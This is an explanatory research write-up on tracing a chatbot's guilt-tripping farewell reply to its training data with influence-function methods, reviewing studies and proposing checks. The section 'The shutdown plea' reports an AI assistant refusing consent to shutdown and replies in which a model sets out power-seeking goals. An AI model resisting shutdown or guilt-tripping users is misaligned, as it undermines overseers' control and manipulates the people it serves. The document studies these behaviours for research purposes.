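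All this compression reduces accuracy. Li and colleagues also retrained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, on random halves of its data and compared the results with each method's predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.39 for EK-FAC, 0.34 for the best version of LoRIF, 0.31 for LoGra and 0.26 for TrackStar. EK-FAC took 20 hours to score 487 queries, while the others took under five minutes, not counting the time to build their indexes.

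A variant that takes less compute shortens the gradient calculation itself. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) dropped the curvature correction and ran the backward pass through only the last four blocks of the network. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They chose four blocks by testing how well the gradients predicted which mathematics problems a model would newly solve after training, which is little evidence that four blocks would be enough for tracing guilt trips. Choe and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a subset of layers can't capture a document's overall influence.

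### Software

LoGra comes with the LogIX package, which adds gradient logging to existing training code. For most new projects, the more complete choice is probably *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library designed for large models and pretraining datasets. It includes TrackStar, SOURCE and MAGIC. According to its documentation, it can save gradients or compare them with queries as it computes them, score single tokens, and spread the work over several machines. Its introductory example uses a model with 14 million parameters and 10,000 documents from the Pile, so a researcher can check the signs and settings before paying for a larger run.

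### Choosing a method for the goodnight reply

**With one GPU-day**, a practical plan is to score about 100,000 candidates with EK-FAC, without building an index. Some candidates come from a keyword search, some from an embedding search with the reproach rewritten for other settings, and the rest are chosen at random. One query is the average of the thirty guilt-tripping farewells, and the other three are different kinds of control. At the speeds that Choe and colleagues report for an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100, scoring 512-token candidates against these four queries takes about nine hours, and estimating the curvature from 5 million tokens takes another four. If the random documents score as high as the selected ones, the searches missed the documents that matter.

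**With a research cluster**, I would build a LoRIF or TrackStar index, because a saved index lets the researcher try new controls without another pass over the corpus. At the speed of Li and colleagues' H200, 64 GPUs can process about 360 billion tokens in a week with a 7-billion-parameter model. That is 6% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, but more than the 300 billion tokens on which each Pythia model trained. If a Pythia model also gives the guilt trip a higher probability than the controls, I would index all of its training text rather than a small part of Olmo's. Otherwise, I would index a random sample of Olmo's mix and the candidates from the searches.

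A developer with its own infrastructure should index the whole corpus. For a future model, saving compressed gradients during training may take less compute, because training computes gradients anyway. EleutherAI's *Tracing the memory of neural nets with data attribution*, the September 2025 release notes for Bergson, reports that this adds about 17% to running time, though not for a run of trillions of tokens. Gradients saved this way come from many successive versions of the model, so the developer should compare each one with the reply's gradient at a nearby checkpoint, as TracIn does.

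Anyone with an index should also rescore its top 10,000 documents using EK-FAC and uncompressed gradients. Computing those gradients takes minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, and rescoring removes the compression errors from the part of the ranking that people will read.

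## Reading the top-ranked documents: what published traces show

No one seems to have published a list of the top-ranked passages for a manipulative reply, but Grosse and colleagues published one for something close to it, an AI assistant's plea to stay switched on.

### The shutdown plea

In this exchange, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to a shutdown. The assistant refuses, saying that it "would prefer to continue existing and learning" and that it enjoys living. This appeals to the user's sympathy, but it is milder than the goodnight reply ("Fine, leave. Everyone does in the end.") because the assistant states openly what it wants and doesn't blame the user.

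Grosse and colleagues ranked 512-token training passages for this reply on models of different sizes. On the smallest, with 810 million parameters, all top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the exchange but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One is about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing" under their own authority. Another is about an Israeli government that supposedly had no right to "continue existing".

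For the largest model (52 billion parameters), the top passages share few words with the reply. The top-ranked one comes from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. A crew is about to leave behind a spaceship and its computer, Hal, who is sorry that they can't stay and asks why. One of the crew wonders whether Hal is lonely. The situation is the same as in the goodnight example, apart from the spaceship.

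In the second passage, a man dying of thirst in the desert is too weak to crawl away from a snake. The third is a monologue about chronic illness in which Body, Brain and Depression argue. It came from a separate search that used the keyword filter.

According to Grosse and colleagues, the three passages share the theme of wanting to go on living or operating when the end may be near. This fits Hal well but the man in the desert less well, since he has mostly resigned himself to dying. A reader who has just seen the shutdown plea could probably connect it to many passages about death, so the longer list is better evidence. Grosse and colleagues describe that list as largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living being, often one that wants to survive.

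They found the same difference between small and large models for two replies in which the assistant played a dangerous AI. The numbers in the table are influence scores.

| Reply | A top passage at 810 million parameters | A top passage at 52 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plan for making paperclips that includes defending the factory and using up all resources | The word "paper", repeated hundreds of times (0.910) | An article on machines that might hide their abilities until humans can't stop them (0.075) |
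| A statement that its goal is to gain power and resources | A page about Minecraft servers that mentions defending yourself against hostile players (0.229) | An essay on why a robot sent to fetch coffee might disable its off switch (0.088) |

Both passages in the last column warn about the behaviour, but both made the reply more likely. This fits the earlier point that the training loss has no term for the author's attitude. A page that condemns guilt trips could therefore rank high for the goodnight reply.

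### Shared words or shared themes?

Later work describes influence scores in two ways that seem to conflict. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites Grosse and colleagues as showing that larger models rely on text that is more abstractly related to the reply. But Kowal and colleagues developed their concept measurement because influence scores tend to favour surface resemblance.

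The 2023 results contain both patterns, and which one appears depends on the model's size and on the reply. When the query was a famous quotation, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the top 100 passages contained it almost word for word for every model.

The ranking also depends on which layers are used. Grosse and colleagues took the 10,000 top passages for the reply about gaining power and ranked them again using only a third of the 52-billion-parameter model's layers at a time. With the upper third, the top passage was a text on business management that contains the phrase "survive and thrive", which is also in the reply. With the lower third, it was a page about fake "superintelligent" video, and with the middle third, it was the essay about the coffee robot. For the goodnight reply, ranking the passages again with the middle layers would take little compute and would bring up passages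 with a similar theme.

### How widely the influence was spread

If a passage has an influence of 0.1, adding another copy of it to the training data should raise the log-probability of the whole reply by about 0.1. The goodnight reply had an invented log-probability of −15.35, so another copy of such a passage would change it by less than 1%. Scores above 0.1 were rare on the 52-billion-parameter model, and none of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a passage above 1. They conclude that the model learned these replies from many passages together.

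Influence was still very uneven. On a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. But in a scan of five million passages, the top 1% is 50,000, far more than anyone will read.

The highest scores approximately followed a power law. For the shutdown plea, the fitted curve has such a heavy tail that its standard deviation is infinite. If the fit is right, a longer search would keep finding passages with much higher scores than any before. The published scans covered at least 10 million passages, or about 5 billion tokens, only a fraction of the corpus. The Hal passage ranked first in the scan, but passages elsewhere in the corpus may well score higher.

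### Why the order of words matters

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the top passages for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the office before the name. To test this, they wrote passages about an invented country, Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording a passage hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped to about what the name alone would produce.

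Translation showed the same effect. A passage with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. With the two languages swapped, its influence was 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

They suggest that a model's lower layers represent the preceding text and its upper layers predict the next words. If so, learning to predict "George Washington" changes different parameters from learning to represent it as input.

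For the goodnight reply, this predicts a high score for a scene in which someone says goodnight and then gets a reproach. A scene that opens with the reproach and ends with the goodnight should score much lower, as should an advice page that prints the guilt trip before explaining when people use it, though a human reader would find both just as relevant. A researcher can check this by swapping the order in a top passage and recomputing its score. Grosse and colleagues caution that the effect concerns influence scores near the end of training, and that full training might still teach a model to generalise across word orders.

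### What the crowdworkers saw

For seven queries, Grosse and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to summarise six of the top passages for each model size and explain how each passage related to the query. The workers found most of them relevant.

One query was about where a bullet would go without gravity or air resistance. On the 52-billion-parameter model, five of the six passages were about physics or bullets. The sixth was about light in photography, and a worker suggested the link might be the word "shots". On a 6.4-billion-parameter model, one worker connected the query to a rowing machine through the word "resistance". Another connected it to a jumble of travel distances, graves and news headlines through words such as "straight line" and "fly".

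The workers were told that the passages might have influenced the chatbot, though they were also asked to report irrelevant ones. Some found a connection even for the rowing machine. Because the workers saw no random passages for comparison, we can't tell how many of those they would also have called relevant.

### Does the trace show imitation?

Grosse and colleagues infer that the assistant was imitating stories in its training data about AIs that want to survive, and articles about how such AIs would behave. No passage was a near copy of any reply, so the assistant would have been imitating themes rather than sentences.

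Alternatively, the assistant may have been planning, and pleaded because pleading might keep it running. If so, Grosse and colleagues would expect passages about complex plans to rank near the top, but they saw none. They call this weak evidence, because a general planning ability might come from so many documents that none of them stands out.

Even "weak" may overstate this evidence. Ruis and colleagues later found that individual documents influence mathematical reasoning much less than factual answers, and planning is probably more like reasoning. Influence functions can also miss abilities that require many parameters to change together, and planning may well be one. The top passages might therefore contain no plans whether or not the model was planning. Imitation and planning can also coexist, since a model could learn a lonely machine's goals from novels and then plan how to achieve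 them.

The scores also came from smaller, pretrained models, not from the assistant that wrote the reply. Post-training might have taught the assistant to refuse a shutdown, or simply to talk about itself as someone with preferences.

The trace does support the narrower claim that text about machines with a will to live helped a pretrained model become able to produce such a plea. Tracing the goodnight reply in the same way might find farewell scenes with lonely speakers.

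### Stock phrase or general tactic?

Ruis and colleagues asked whether language models answer reasoning questions by retrieving answers or by applying a general procedure. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines, and linear equations.

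The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of factual questions on the smaller model and 30% on the larger. For mathematical questions, it almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the 5 million documents. In three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task, a document that was influential for one question tended to be influential for others of the same type. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next. For questions about slopes, the top 100 documents often included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in formulas or in code.

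When a model produces a guilt trip, it might have learned "Everyone does in the end" as a stock phrase, or it might have learned to treat a departure as abandonment, whatever the wording. To find out which, a researcher could calculate every document's influence contrast for each of the thirty guilt-tripping farewells and check how well the contrasts agree across farewells. Strong agreement would suggest a shared tactic. Each farewell needs its own control reply, because subtracting the same control from all thirty would make their scores agree even if the guilt trips had nothing in common.

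### Why single documents are hard to interpret

Because of the heavy tail, the top of a ranking depends on which documents the search covered. Approximations add further errors, and documents interact, so the effect of a memoir may depend on which novels were also in the training data. Even a correct score can be hard to explain, since Chang and colleagues found that a passage can make an answer more likely without stating it.

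Evidence from fine-tuning is also discouraging. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested removing the documents that attribution methods ranked as most responsible for behaviours a model had picked up in fine-tuning. This generally worked no better than removing random documents. The result may not hold for pretraining data, but it is a reason not to base an explanation on a handful of top-ranked documents.

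Averaging the scores of similar documents should reduce random error. If the errors are independent, the average of 10,000 scores has a hundredth of the random error of one score.

### From documents to regions of the corpus

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, used such averages to find out which kinds of text support social reasoning in Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. They removed duplicates from its pretraining mix, which left about 1.26 billion documents. A classifier assigned each web page and PDF, about 87% of the total, to one of 24 topics (such as Social Life or Literature) and one of 24 formats (such as Q&A Forum or News Article), giving 576 bins. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, about 5.7 million in all.

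They scored the sample with TrackStar for four multiple-choice tests:

| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social | SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | MMLU Social Sciences |
| Scientific and technical | ARC-Challenge | MMLU STEM |

Like Ruis and colleagues, they computed the document gradients on the base model and the query gradients on the post-trained one. For each test, they averaged the scores in each bin and converted the averages to z-scores:

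z = (average for the bin − mean over all bins) / standard deviation over all bins

#### Social reasoning had a different profile

Technical documentation was the most helpful format for the other three tests, with average z-scores between 1.97 and 2.40. Customer support was the most helpful for SocialIQA, with an average z-score of 1.07. Literature and Social Life had positive averages only for SocialIQA. SocialIQA's bin scores correlated with those of the other tests at only 0.06, 0.22 and 0.09, while the other tests' scores correlated with each other at between 0.53 and 0.86.

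One small bin has a large effect on these results. Literature × Customer Support, which consists mainly of short questions and answers for book clubs, had a z-score of 16.0 for SocialIQA. The squares of 576 z-scores add up to 576, and 16² is 256, so this bin accounts for 44% of the variation between bins. It also contributes about 0.67 of customer support's average of 1.07. Leaving it out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the two MMLU tests by roughly 0.3, though SocialIQA would probably still differ most from the other benchmarks.

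If many documents in a bin like this follow one template, their errors would be alike, and averaging wouldn't cancel them out. Matlin and colleagues removed duplicates by document identifier, which wouldn't catch the same text under two identifiers. The result for Social Life looks more reliable. Its average for SocialIQA was 0.59 higher than for the other tests, with a confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.85, while the interval for Literature runs from 0.01 to 2.94.

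Creative writing was close to neutral as a format, so the results don't support the simple explanation that models learn about people from novels. Half of the top 20 bins for SocialIQA were conversational or personal, such as questions and answers about social life. The other half included industrial documentation and legal notices.

Bin averages also measure influence per document, not a bin's total influence. The book-club bin contains about 34,000 documents, while the bin for literary creative writing contains 10.7 million. Even if the average story has a much weaker effect than the average book-club page, the stories could easily have more influence in total.

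#### The check by unlearning

To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning, which trains a model further so that it does worse on chosen documents while keeping its other abilities. For each topic, they applied this to the base model, using either the documents with the highest influence on a test or random documents from the same topic.

On SocialIQA, forgetting the influential documents lowered accuracy more than forgetting random ones, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.00001). The evidence for this effect was weak on MMLU STEM and absent on MMLU Social Sciences. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents lowered accuracy slightly less than forgetting random ones.

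Matlin and colleagues also tested whether models recognise hints, faux pas and the motives behind odd remarks. Unlearning documents about social life lowered accuracy on these tasks by about 24 percentage points more than a control, while unlearning science and mathematics had almost no effect. But Social Life, the most important topic by this measure, was in the middle of the influence ranking, so a researcher relying on influence scores would have missed it. Across all the topics, influence and unlearning damage were uncorrelated, and the team bases its finding about Social Life on the unlearning alone.

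The whole project took the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on an H200 GPU. Its subject is related to manipulation, since anyone who wants to make a user feel guilty has to predict what will work, but the same understanding helps a chatbot comfort people. The bins sort text by topic and format, and a Q&A page about relationships can contain a guilt trip, a complaint about one or advice on how to respond.

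### Sorting the documents for the goodnight reply

To trace a guilt trip, a researcher also needs to know what each document does with guilt trips. Four labels cover most cases:

- **Enacts:** the author is trying to manipulate someone. An unsubscribe page asks, "Was it something we did?"
- **Depicts:** a character or a remembered person does it, as in the novel with the reproachful father.
- **Describes:** the text explains the tactic neutrally, as an encyclopedia does.
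- **Condemns:** the text warns against it, perhaps quoting examples.

A fifth label, "none of these", keeps readers from forcing a connection.

1. Rank the documents by their influence contrast, averaged over the thirty farewells and several controls. Take the top 200 and the bottom 200.
2. Draw 2,000 random documents from the same candidates. If guilt trips occur in one document in a thousand, a random sample of 200 would contain none 82% of the time.
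3. For long documents, cut out a passage of fixed length. In the top and bottom groups, use the passage with the most influence. In the random group, choose the passage by the same rule, because a guilt trip is easier to find in a well-chosen excerpt.
4. Shuffle everything and hide the scores. Two people label each passage separately, without knowing which group it came from, and then compare their labels. A language model can set aside the obviously unrelated passages first if people check a sample of what it discards.
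5. Compare the share of each label in the three groups.

With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Label | Top 200 | Bottom 200 | 2,000 random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enacts | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Depicts | 20% | 3% | 1% |
| Describes | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Condemns | 8% | 9% | 0.3% |
| None of these | 64% | 85% | 98.3% |

Passages that depict guilt trips are 20 times as common at the top of the ranking as in the random sample, but only three times as common at the bottom. This is reasonable evidence that such scenes tend to favour the goodnight reply over its controls. Passages that enact guilt trips are even more overrepresented at the top, but 0.2% of 2,000 is four passages, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

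Warnings are also equally common at the top and bottom of the ranking, and far more common at both ends than in the random sample. Some of them therefore favour the guilt trip and others favour the controls. Someone who read only the top 200 would miss this and might conclude that advice pages taught the chatbot to guilt-trip people. The difference might depend on whether a user's goodbye appears before or after the guilt trip on the page. Ruis and colleagues saw a similar pattern for mathematics, where code was overrepresented at both ends of the ranking.

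The random documents used for comparison have to come from the same candidates as the ranked ones. If a search for guilt trips supplied most of the candidates, guilt trips will be common among the top-ranked documents even if the influence scores are pure noise. Comparing the top 200 with random web pages would then measure how well the search worked.

Readers should also record what the top-ranked "none of these" passages have in common. The story of the man in the desert would get this label because nobody in it pressures anyone. If a quarter of the top passages were about loneliness or death, the four labels alone would not show it.

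## Checking whether the ranking follows manipulation or something else

The top of the ranking for the goodnight reply ("Fine, leave. Everyone does in the end.") might be full of short, gloomy lines of dialogue, many of them guilt trips. The guilt trips may rank high because they are guilt trips, or only because they are short, gloomy dialogue. Long documents and garbled text can also reach the top for reasons that have little to do with the reply. A researcher can test for most of these problems without training another model.

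### Shared form

In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether a training example's gradient reflects its subject or the form of its answer. They took questions from five benchmarks (covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and code) and rewrote them in seven answer formats. Two formats required a yes-or-no judgement, four required one of four labelled options, and one required an answer in JSON, a data format. This produced 35 datasets in which subject and format varied independently.

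They computed the gradients of 64 examples from each dataset, using only the loss on the answer, and averaged the cosine similarities between examples from different datasets. Individual gradients are noisy, which lowers this average even if two datasets push the model in the same direction. To correct for the noise, they used

alignment = (average cosine between A and B) / √(average cosine within A × average cosine within B)

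For example, if the average cosine is 0.2 within A, 0.05 within B and 0.04 between them, the alignment is 0.04 / 0.1, or 0.4.

That is about the value for datasets with different subjects but the same kind of answer format. When the questions were the same but the kind of answer format differed, the alignment was about 0. The pattern held for models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and from early pretraining checkpoints through post-trained models.

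They also looked at what LESS, a 2024 method that uses gradients to select fine-tuning data for a particular test, selected from a pool of about 270,000 examples. For a multiple-choice test, letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. Written-out reasoning was 2.4 times as common for a reasoning test, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for a test with short answers. Letter answers still made up only about 3% of the multiple-choice selection, because they were under 1% of the pool. The share of long answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of that selection.

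Kim and colleagues stress that they studied the influence of fine-tuning examples, which is a separate question from the influence of pretraining documents on a model's replies. Using pretraining checkpoints doesn't remove this limit, because the examples were still questions and answers. Two other differences should make the effect weaker for the goodnight reply. When an answer is just "B", the loss covers a single letter that contains nothing about science or history, whereas the loss on a guilt trip covers words that carry much of its content. The experiment also used plain gradients, without the curvature correction that reduces the weight of directions shared by much of the corpus.

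Manipulation also depends partly on form, so a ranking that followed only the subject would be wrong. "He left, and she felt abandoned" has the same subject as the goodnight reply but puts no pressure on anyone. "After all I've cooked for you, you won't even taste it?" has a different subject but uses the reply's tactic. However, some formal features, such as addressing an accusation to the listener, help make a sentence a guilt trip, while others, such as being a two-sentence text message, just happen to be present in the goodnight reply.

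To separate the effect of the tactic from that of the format, a researcher could copy Kim and colleagues' design. They would write guilt trips and plain goodbyes as text messages, letters and scenes from novels, with 64 passages for each combination. If the gradients for guilt trips in text messages align better with those for plain goodbyes in text messages than with those for guilt trips in letters, format affects alignment more than the tactic does. This test needs only 384 gradients. Kim and colleagues computed 2,240 for a 7-billion-parameter model in about an hour on one GPU.

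If the format does turn out to have the stronger effect, ranking each format separately would keep text messages from pushing the best letters down the list.

### How often the top documents have the property

Even a good ranking will contain some documents without guilt trips, so it helps to know how many to expect. Sindlinger and colleagues measured this for properties that they could remove from the training text. They trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the sentences that had a given property. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed sentences probably made the difference there. For each of these items, they scored about 5 million training sentences and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

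The table shows results for their largest models, which had 356 million parameters and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. All the rankings use the influence contrast between a correct sentence and an incorrect one.

| Property, with an example | Accuracy with and without the sentences | Top ten: gradient similarity | Top ten: TrackStar | Top ten: K-FAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantifiers after "there are" ("There are few cars") | 98%, 91% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
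| Words that need a negative or similar context ("I'm not playing anymore") | 86%, 54% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 59%, 45% | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") | 75%, 50% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC did best on all four. TrackStar did best for facts, such as the capital of Poland. But at most 35% of the top-ten sentences mentioned both the subject and the answer for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia.

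Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Among the top sentences for facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the two names. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model had probably learned many of the facts in other ways.

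So the trace of the goodnight reply hasn't necessarily failed if most of the top 200 passages contain no guilt trip. A passage in which someone sulks when a friend leaves, but says nothing reproachful, may be the equivalent of the boy's knee.

Other results are less encouraging for tracing manipulation. When K-FAC found a sentence with a reflexive pronoun, the pronoun was the same as in the test sentence 96% of the time. For words such as "anymore", the match was exact 79% of the time. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, because it only had to look for "himself". It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on everything else. No particular word marks a guilt trip, so neither the exact matches nor BM25's success is likely to carry over to manipulation.

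Sindlinger and colleagues also chose properties that a model should learn from specific sentences and that a filter can find. But their filter for word order in questions caught only 62% of the cases in a hand-checked sample, so some sentences with the property stayed in the filtered text. A filter for guilt trips would probably do worse. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between the models trained on full and filtered text.

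#### Did the contrast help?

For the quantifiers, word order and facts, ranking by the correct sentence alone gave nearly the same results as ranking by the contrast. For reflexives and words such as "anymore", ranking by the contrast retrieved substantially more of the right sentences. We can't know in advance whether guilt trips will behave like the first group or the second, so it makes sense to compute both rankings.

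Ranking sentences by how much they counted against the incorrect sentence usually worked less well than ranking them by how much they supported the correct one. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the incorrect sentence uses only one of many possible wrong forms ("herself", "themselves" and so on). A control reply has the same weakness, because "Of course. Talk soon" is only one of many harmless ways to answer a goodnight.

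### Long documents and large gradients

A dot product depends on the sizes of the two gradients as well as their directions:

score = size of the reply's gradient × size of the document's gradient × cosine between them

(With a curvature correction, the same equation applies to the corrected gradients.) A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so long documents tend to have large gradients. Text that the model predicts badly, such as a garbled product page, can also have a large gradient. In this invented example, the reply's gradient has size 1.

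| Document | Size of gradient | Cosine with the reply | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garbled product page | 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Chapter of a memoir | 4 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| One-line film subtitle: "Fine, go." | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Ranking by cosine instead of by the score exactly reverses the order. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, that cosine-based scores were generally better than dot products at finding both toxic examples and documents that support a fact.

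However, cosines have their own bias, towards short texts. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test on facts, 22% of the top-ranked sentences had no full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to rescaling gradients to unit length, since the city's name accounts for much more of the gradient in such a short fragment than in a long sentence. For the goodnight reply, cosines could similarly favour subtitles and one-line forum posts over a memoir that contains a dozen reproaches among thousands of other words.

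Cosine similarity does not always remove the effect of length either. LESS uses it partly to keep long answers from dominating, but Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which LESS scores still varied with answer length.

The two rankings also measure different things. The raw score estimates the effect of adding another copy of the whole document, and another copy of a long memoir may have a larger effect than another copy of a subtitle. The cosine measures how closely the direction of the document's push matches the direction that favours the reply, regardless of the push's size. A large raw score can therefore be correct, but it does not show that the memoir is "more manipulative" than the subtitle.

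Splitting the documents into passages of equal length removes most of the problem. The researcher can then check whether a passage's score rises with the size of its gradient, and read the top passages in both rankings. An index like TrackStar's stores only gradients scaled to unit length, so it is worth saving each gradient's original size as an extra number.

### Harmful examples and harmless lookalikes

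The most sceptical test came from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (This is not the team that developed LoRIF.) They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters by training a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of harmless ones and checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful reply was itself harmful. These are the results for Llama 2:

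| Harmless examples | Gradient dot product | DataInf (an approximate influence function) | Similarity of activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 95% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 60 | 29.2% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 230 | 0.1% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

Choosing one of the 250 examples at random would find a harmful one 8% of the time. The dot product did much worse, so some harmless examples must have reached the top for almost every harmful reply. Large gradients are one possible reason. Mistral's results were also erratic, although with 230 harmless examples the dot product scored 21.2%, which is better than chance.

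In other tests, the influence methods did well on arithmetic problems but badly at matching a sentence with others that expressed the same emotion. These tests count an example as correct if it belongs to the same category as the reply, so they suit a similarity search better than an estimate of contribution. The harmful examples are a fairer test. Llama 2 complied with under 1% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and with about 90% when the 20 harmful examples were mixed in, so those 20 were clearly responsible as a group.

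Li and colleagues give three explanations for the failures.

The first possible explanation is that approximations weaken the curvature correction. When few directions have high curvature and damping is heavy, the inverse curvature is almost the same in every direction, so the score is close to a plain dot product. This fits the finding that the corrected and uncorrected methods behaved alike. However, the few high-curvature directions can still matter a lot if the gradients mostly lie along them, and they may well do so because methods such as K-FAC estimate the curvature from gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues later found that K-FAC beat plain gradient similarity on all four grammatical properties they tested, so the correction can help, at least for small pretrained models.

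Their second explanation is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The accuracy of the influence methods fluctuated between checkpoints, while activation similarity stayed accurate. This is a good reason to repeat a trace at a second checkpoint.

The third explanation is that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless examples moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance as fine-tuning on harmful ones (0.13), although only the harmful examples changed how often it complied. But influence scores also depend on direction, and two movements of equal size can have very different scores, so the comparison does little to explain why the scores failed.

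#### What DATE-LM found

DATE-LM compares attribution methods with simpler alternatives on selecting training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best on every task. For selecting pretraining data, a classifier that rates how educational a page is did about as well as the best attribution method early in training and better than all of them later. For tracing facts, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, so that shared words no longer revealed which documents were relevant. Gradient methods then usually found more of these documents than BM25 did.

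The test on toxic and biased examples is the closest to manipulation. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and ranked the examples for a set of unsafe queries. In a harder version, they added safe examples in a similar style, such as refusals of toxic requests. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every other example and about 0.01 or less for a random order. The scores are averages over several datasets. They are for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, except those for WildGuard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful text.

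| Method | Ordinary conversations | With safe lookalikes added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.550 | 0.302 |

The lookalikes barely affected WildGuard but caused large drops in performance for every method based on the fine-tuned model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, activation similarity fell from 0.989 to 0.585, so doing better on the easy version did not prevent a large drop. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are very sensitive to similar style, even when the intent differs. A refusal should also make a harmful reply less likely, so many of these high scores probably have the wrong sign.

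WildGuard recognises unsafe text whether or not that text affected the model, so it isn't an attribution method. Like Kim and colleagues' experiment, this test used fine-tuning data. Still, a page of advice on answering a guilt trip resembles a page that contains one, much as a refusal resembles a harmful answer, so tracing the goodnight reply could fail to distinguish the two pages.

### A checklist for the goodnight reply

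Each check below uses the same 100,000 candidate passages of equal length. The researcher compares the top 200 passages for the goodnight reply with the top 200 from another ranking, and readers label the passages blind, as before. The top 200s from two unrelated rankings would share 0.4 passages on average, so even an overlap of 20 would be far more than expected by chance.

1. **A control reply.** Rank the passages for "Of course. Talk soon", then by the difference between the two replies' scores. If guilt trips are no longer more common at the top than in a random sample after the subtraction, the original ranking mostly followed features that the two replies share, such as being short and informal. If they are still more common, the ranking follows something that the control lacks, which could still be gloom.

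2. **A harmless reply in the same tone.** Repeat the subtraction with the closer control, "Fine, sleep. Everyone does in the end." If the guilt trips disappear from the top this time, tone or phrasing explains the ranking. If they stay and gloomy passages without a reproach move down, the ranking probably follows the reproach. DATE-LM's lookalikes suggest that this is the check a trace is most likely to fail.

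3. **A BM25 baseline.** If BM25 puts mostly the same passages at the top, shared wording is enough to explain the ranking. If the influence ranking contains many more guilt trips in different words, it has found something that a word search missed. A ranking with fewer guilt trips than BM25's could still be better at finding what changed the model's prediction, as TrackStar was for facts.

4. **A shuffled query.** First, put the words of the reply in random order. If the top passages stay the same, the ranking follows vocabulary. If they change, this shows only that word order matters. Next, restore the reply but replace the user's goodnight with "What time is it in Lisbon?" "Fine, leave" is a strange answer to that, and if the ranking hardly changes, it ignores the connection between the goodbye and the reproach. Finally, rank the passages for an unrelated reply, such as a soup recipe. Any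 passage near the top for both the soup and the guilt trip is probably there because of its large gradient or some other general feature. Li and colleagues' harmless examples may have been passages of this kind.

5. **A second checkpoint or seed.** Repeat the trace on a slightly earlier checkpoint. If the guilt trips vanish, the first result may have depended on where training happened to stop. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both checkpoints come from the same training run. A model trained from a different random seed is a better test, if the developer has released one. Changing the approximation is also informative. When Sindlinger and colleagues did this for 16 pairs of sentences per grammatical property, compressing the query gradients gave scores whose rank correlation with those from other versions of K-FAC was only 0.20 to 0.75. Yet the share of top-ten sentences with the right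 property was never more than 6 percentage points below the best version's. So if individual passages change places but guilt trips remain equally common at the top, a claim about guilt trips as a group is still reasonable, while a claim about one particular memoir is not.

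## Testing a suspected source by changing the training data

Suppose the trace of the goodnight reply ("Fine, leave. Everyone does in the end.") passes every check, and the top-ranked documents contain scenes in which someone reproaches a person for leaving. The strongest test of whether these scenes contributed to the reply is to retrain the model without them and see whether the guilt trip becomes less likely. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run such tests on small models and remove whole groups of documents at once.

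### A retraining test for the goodnight reply

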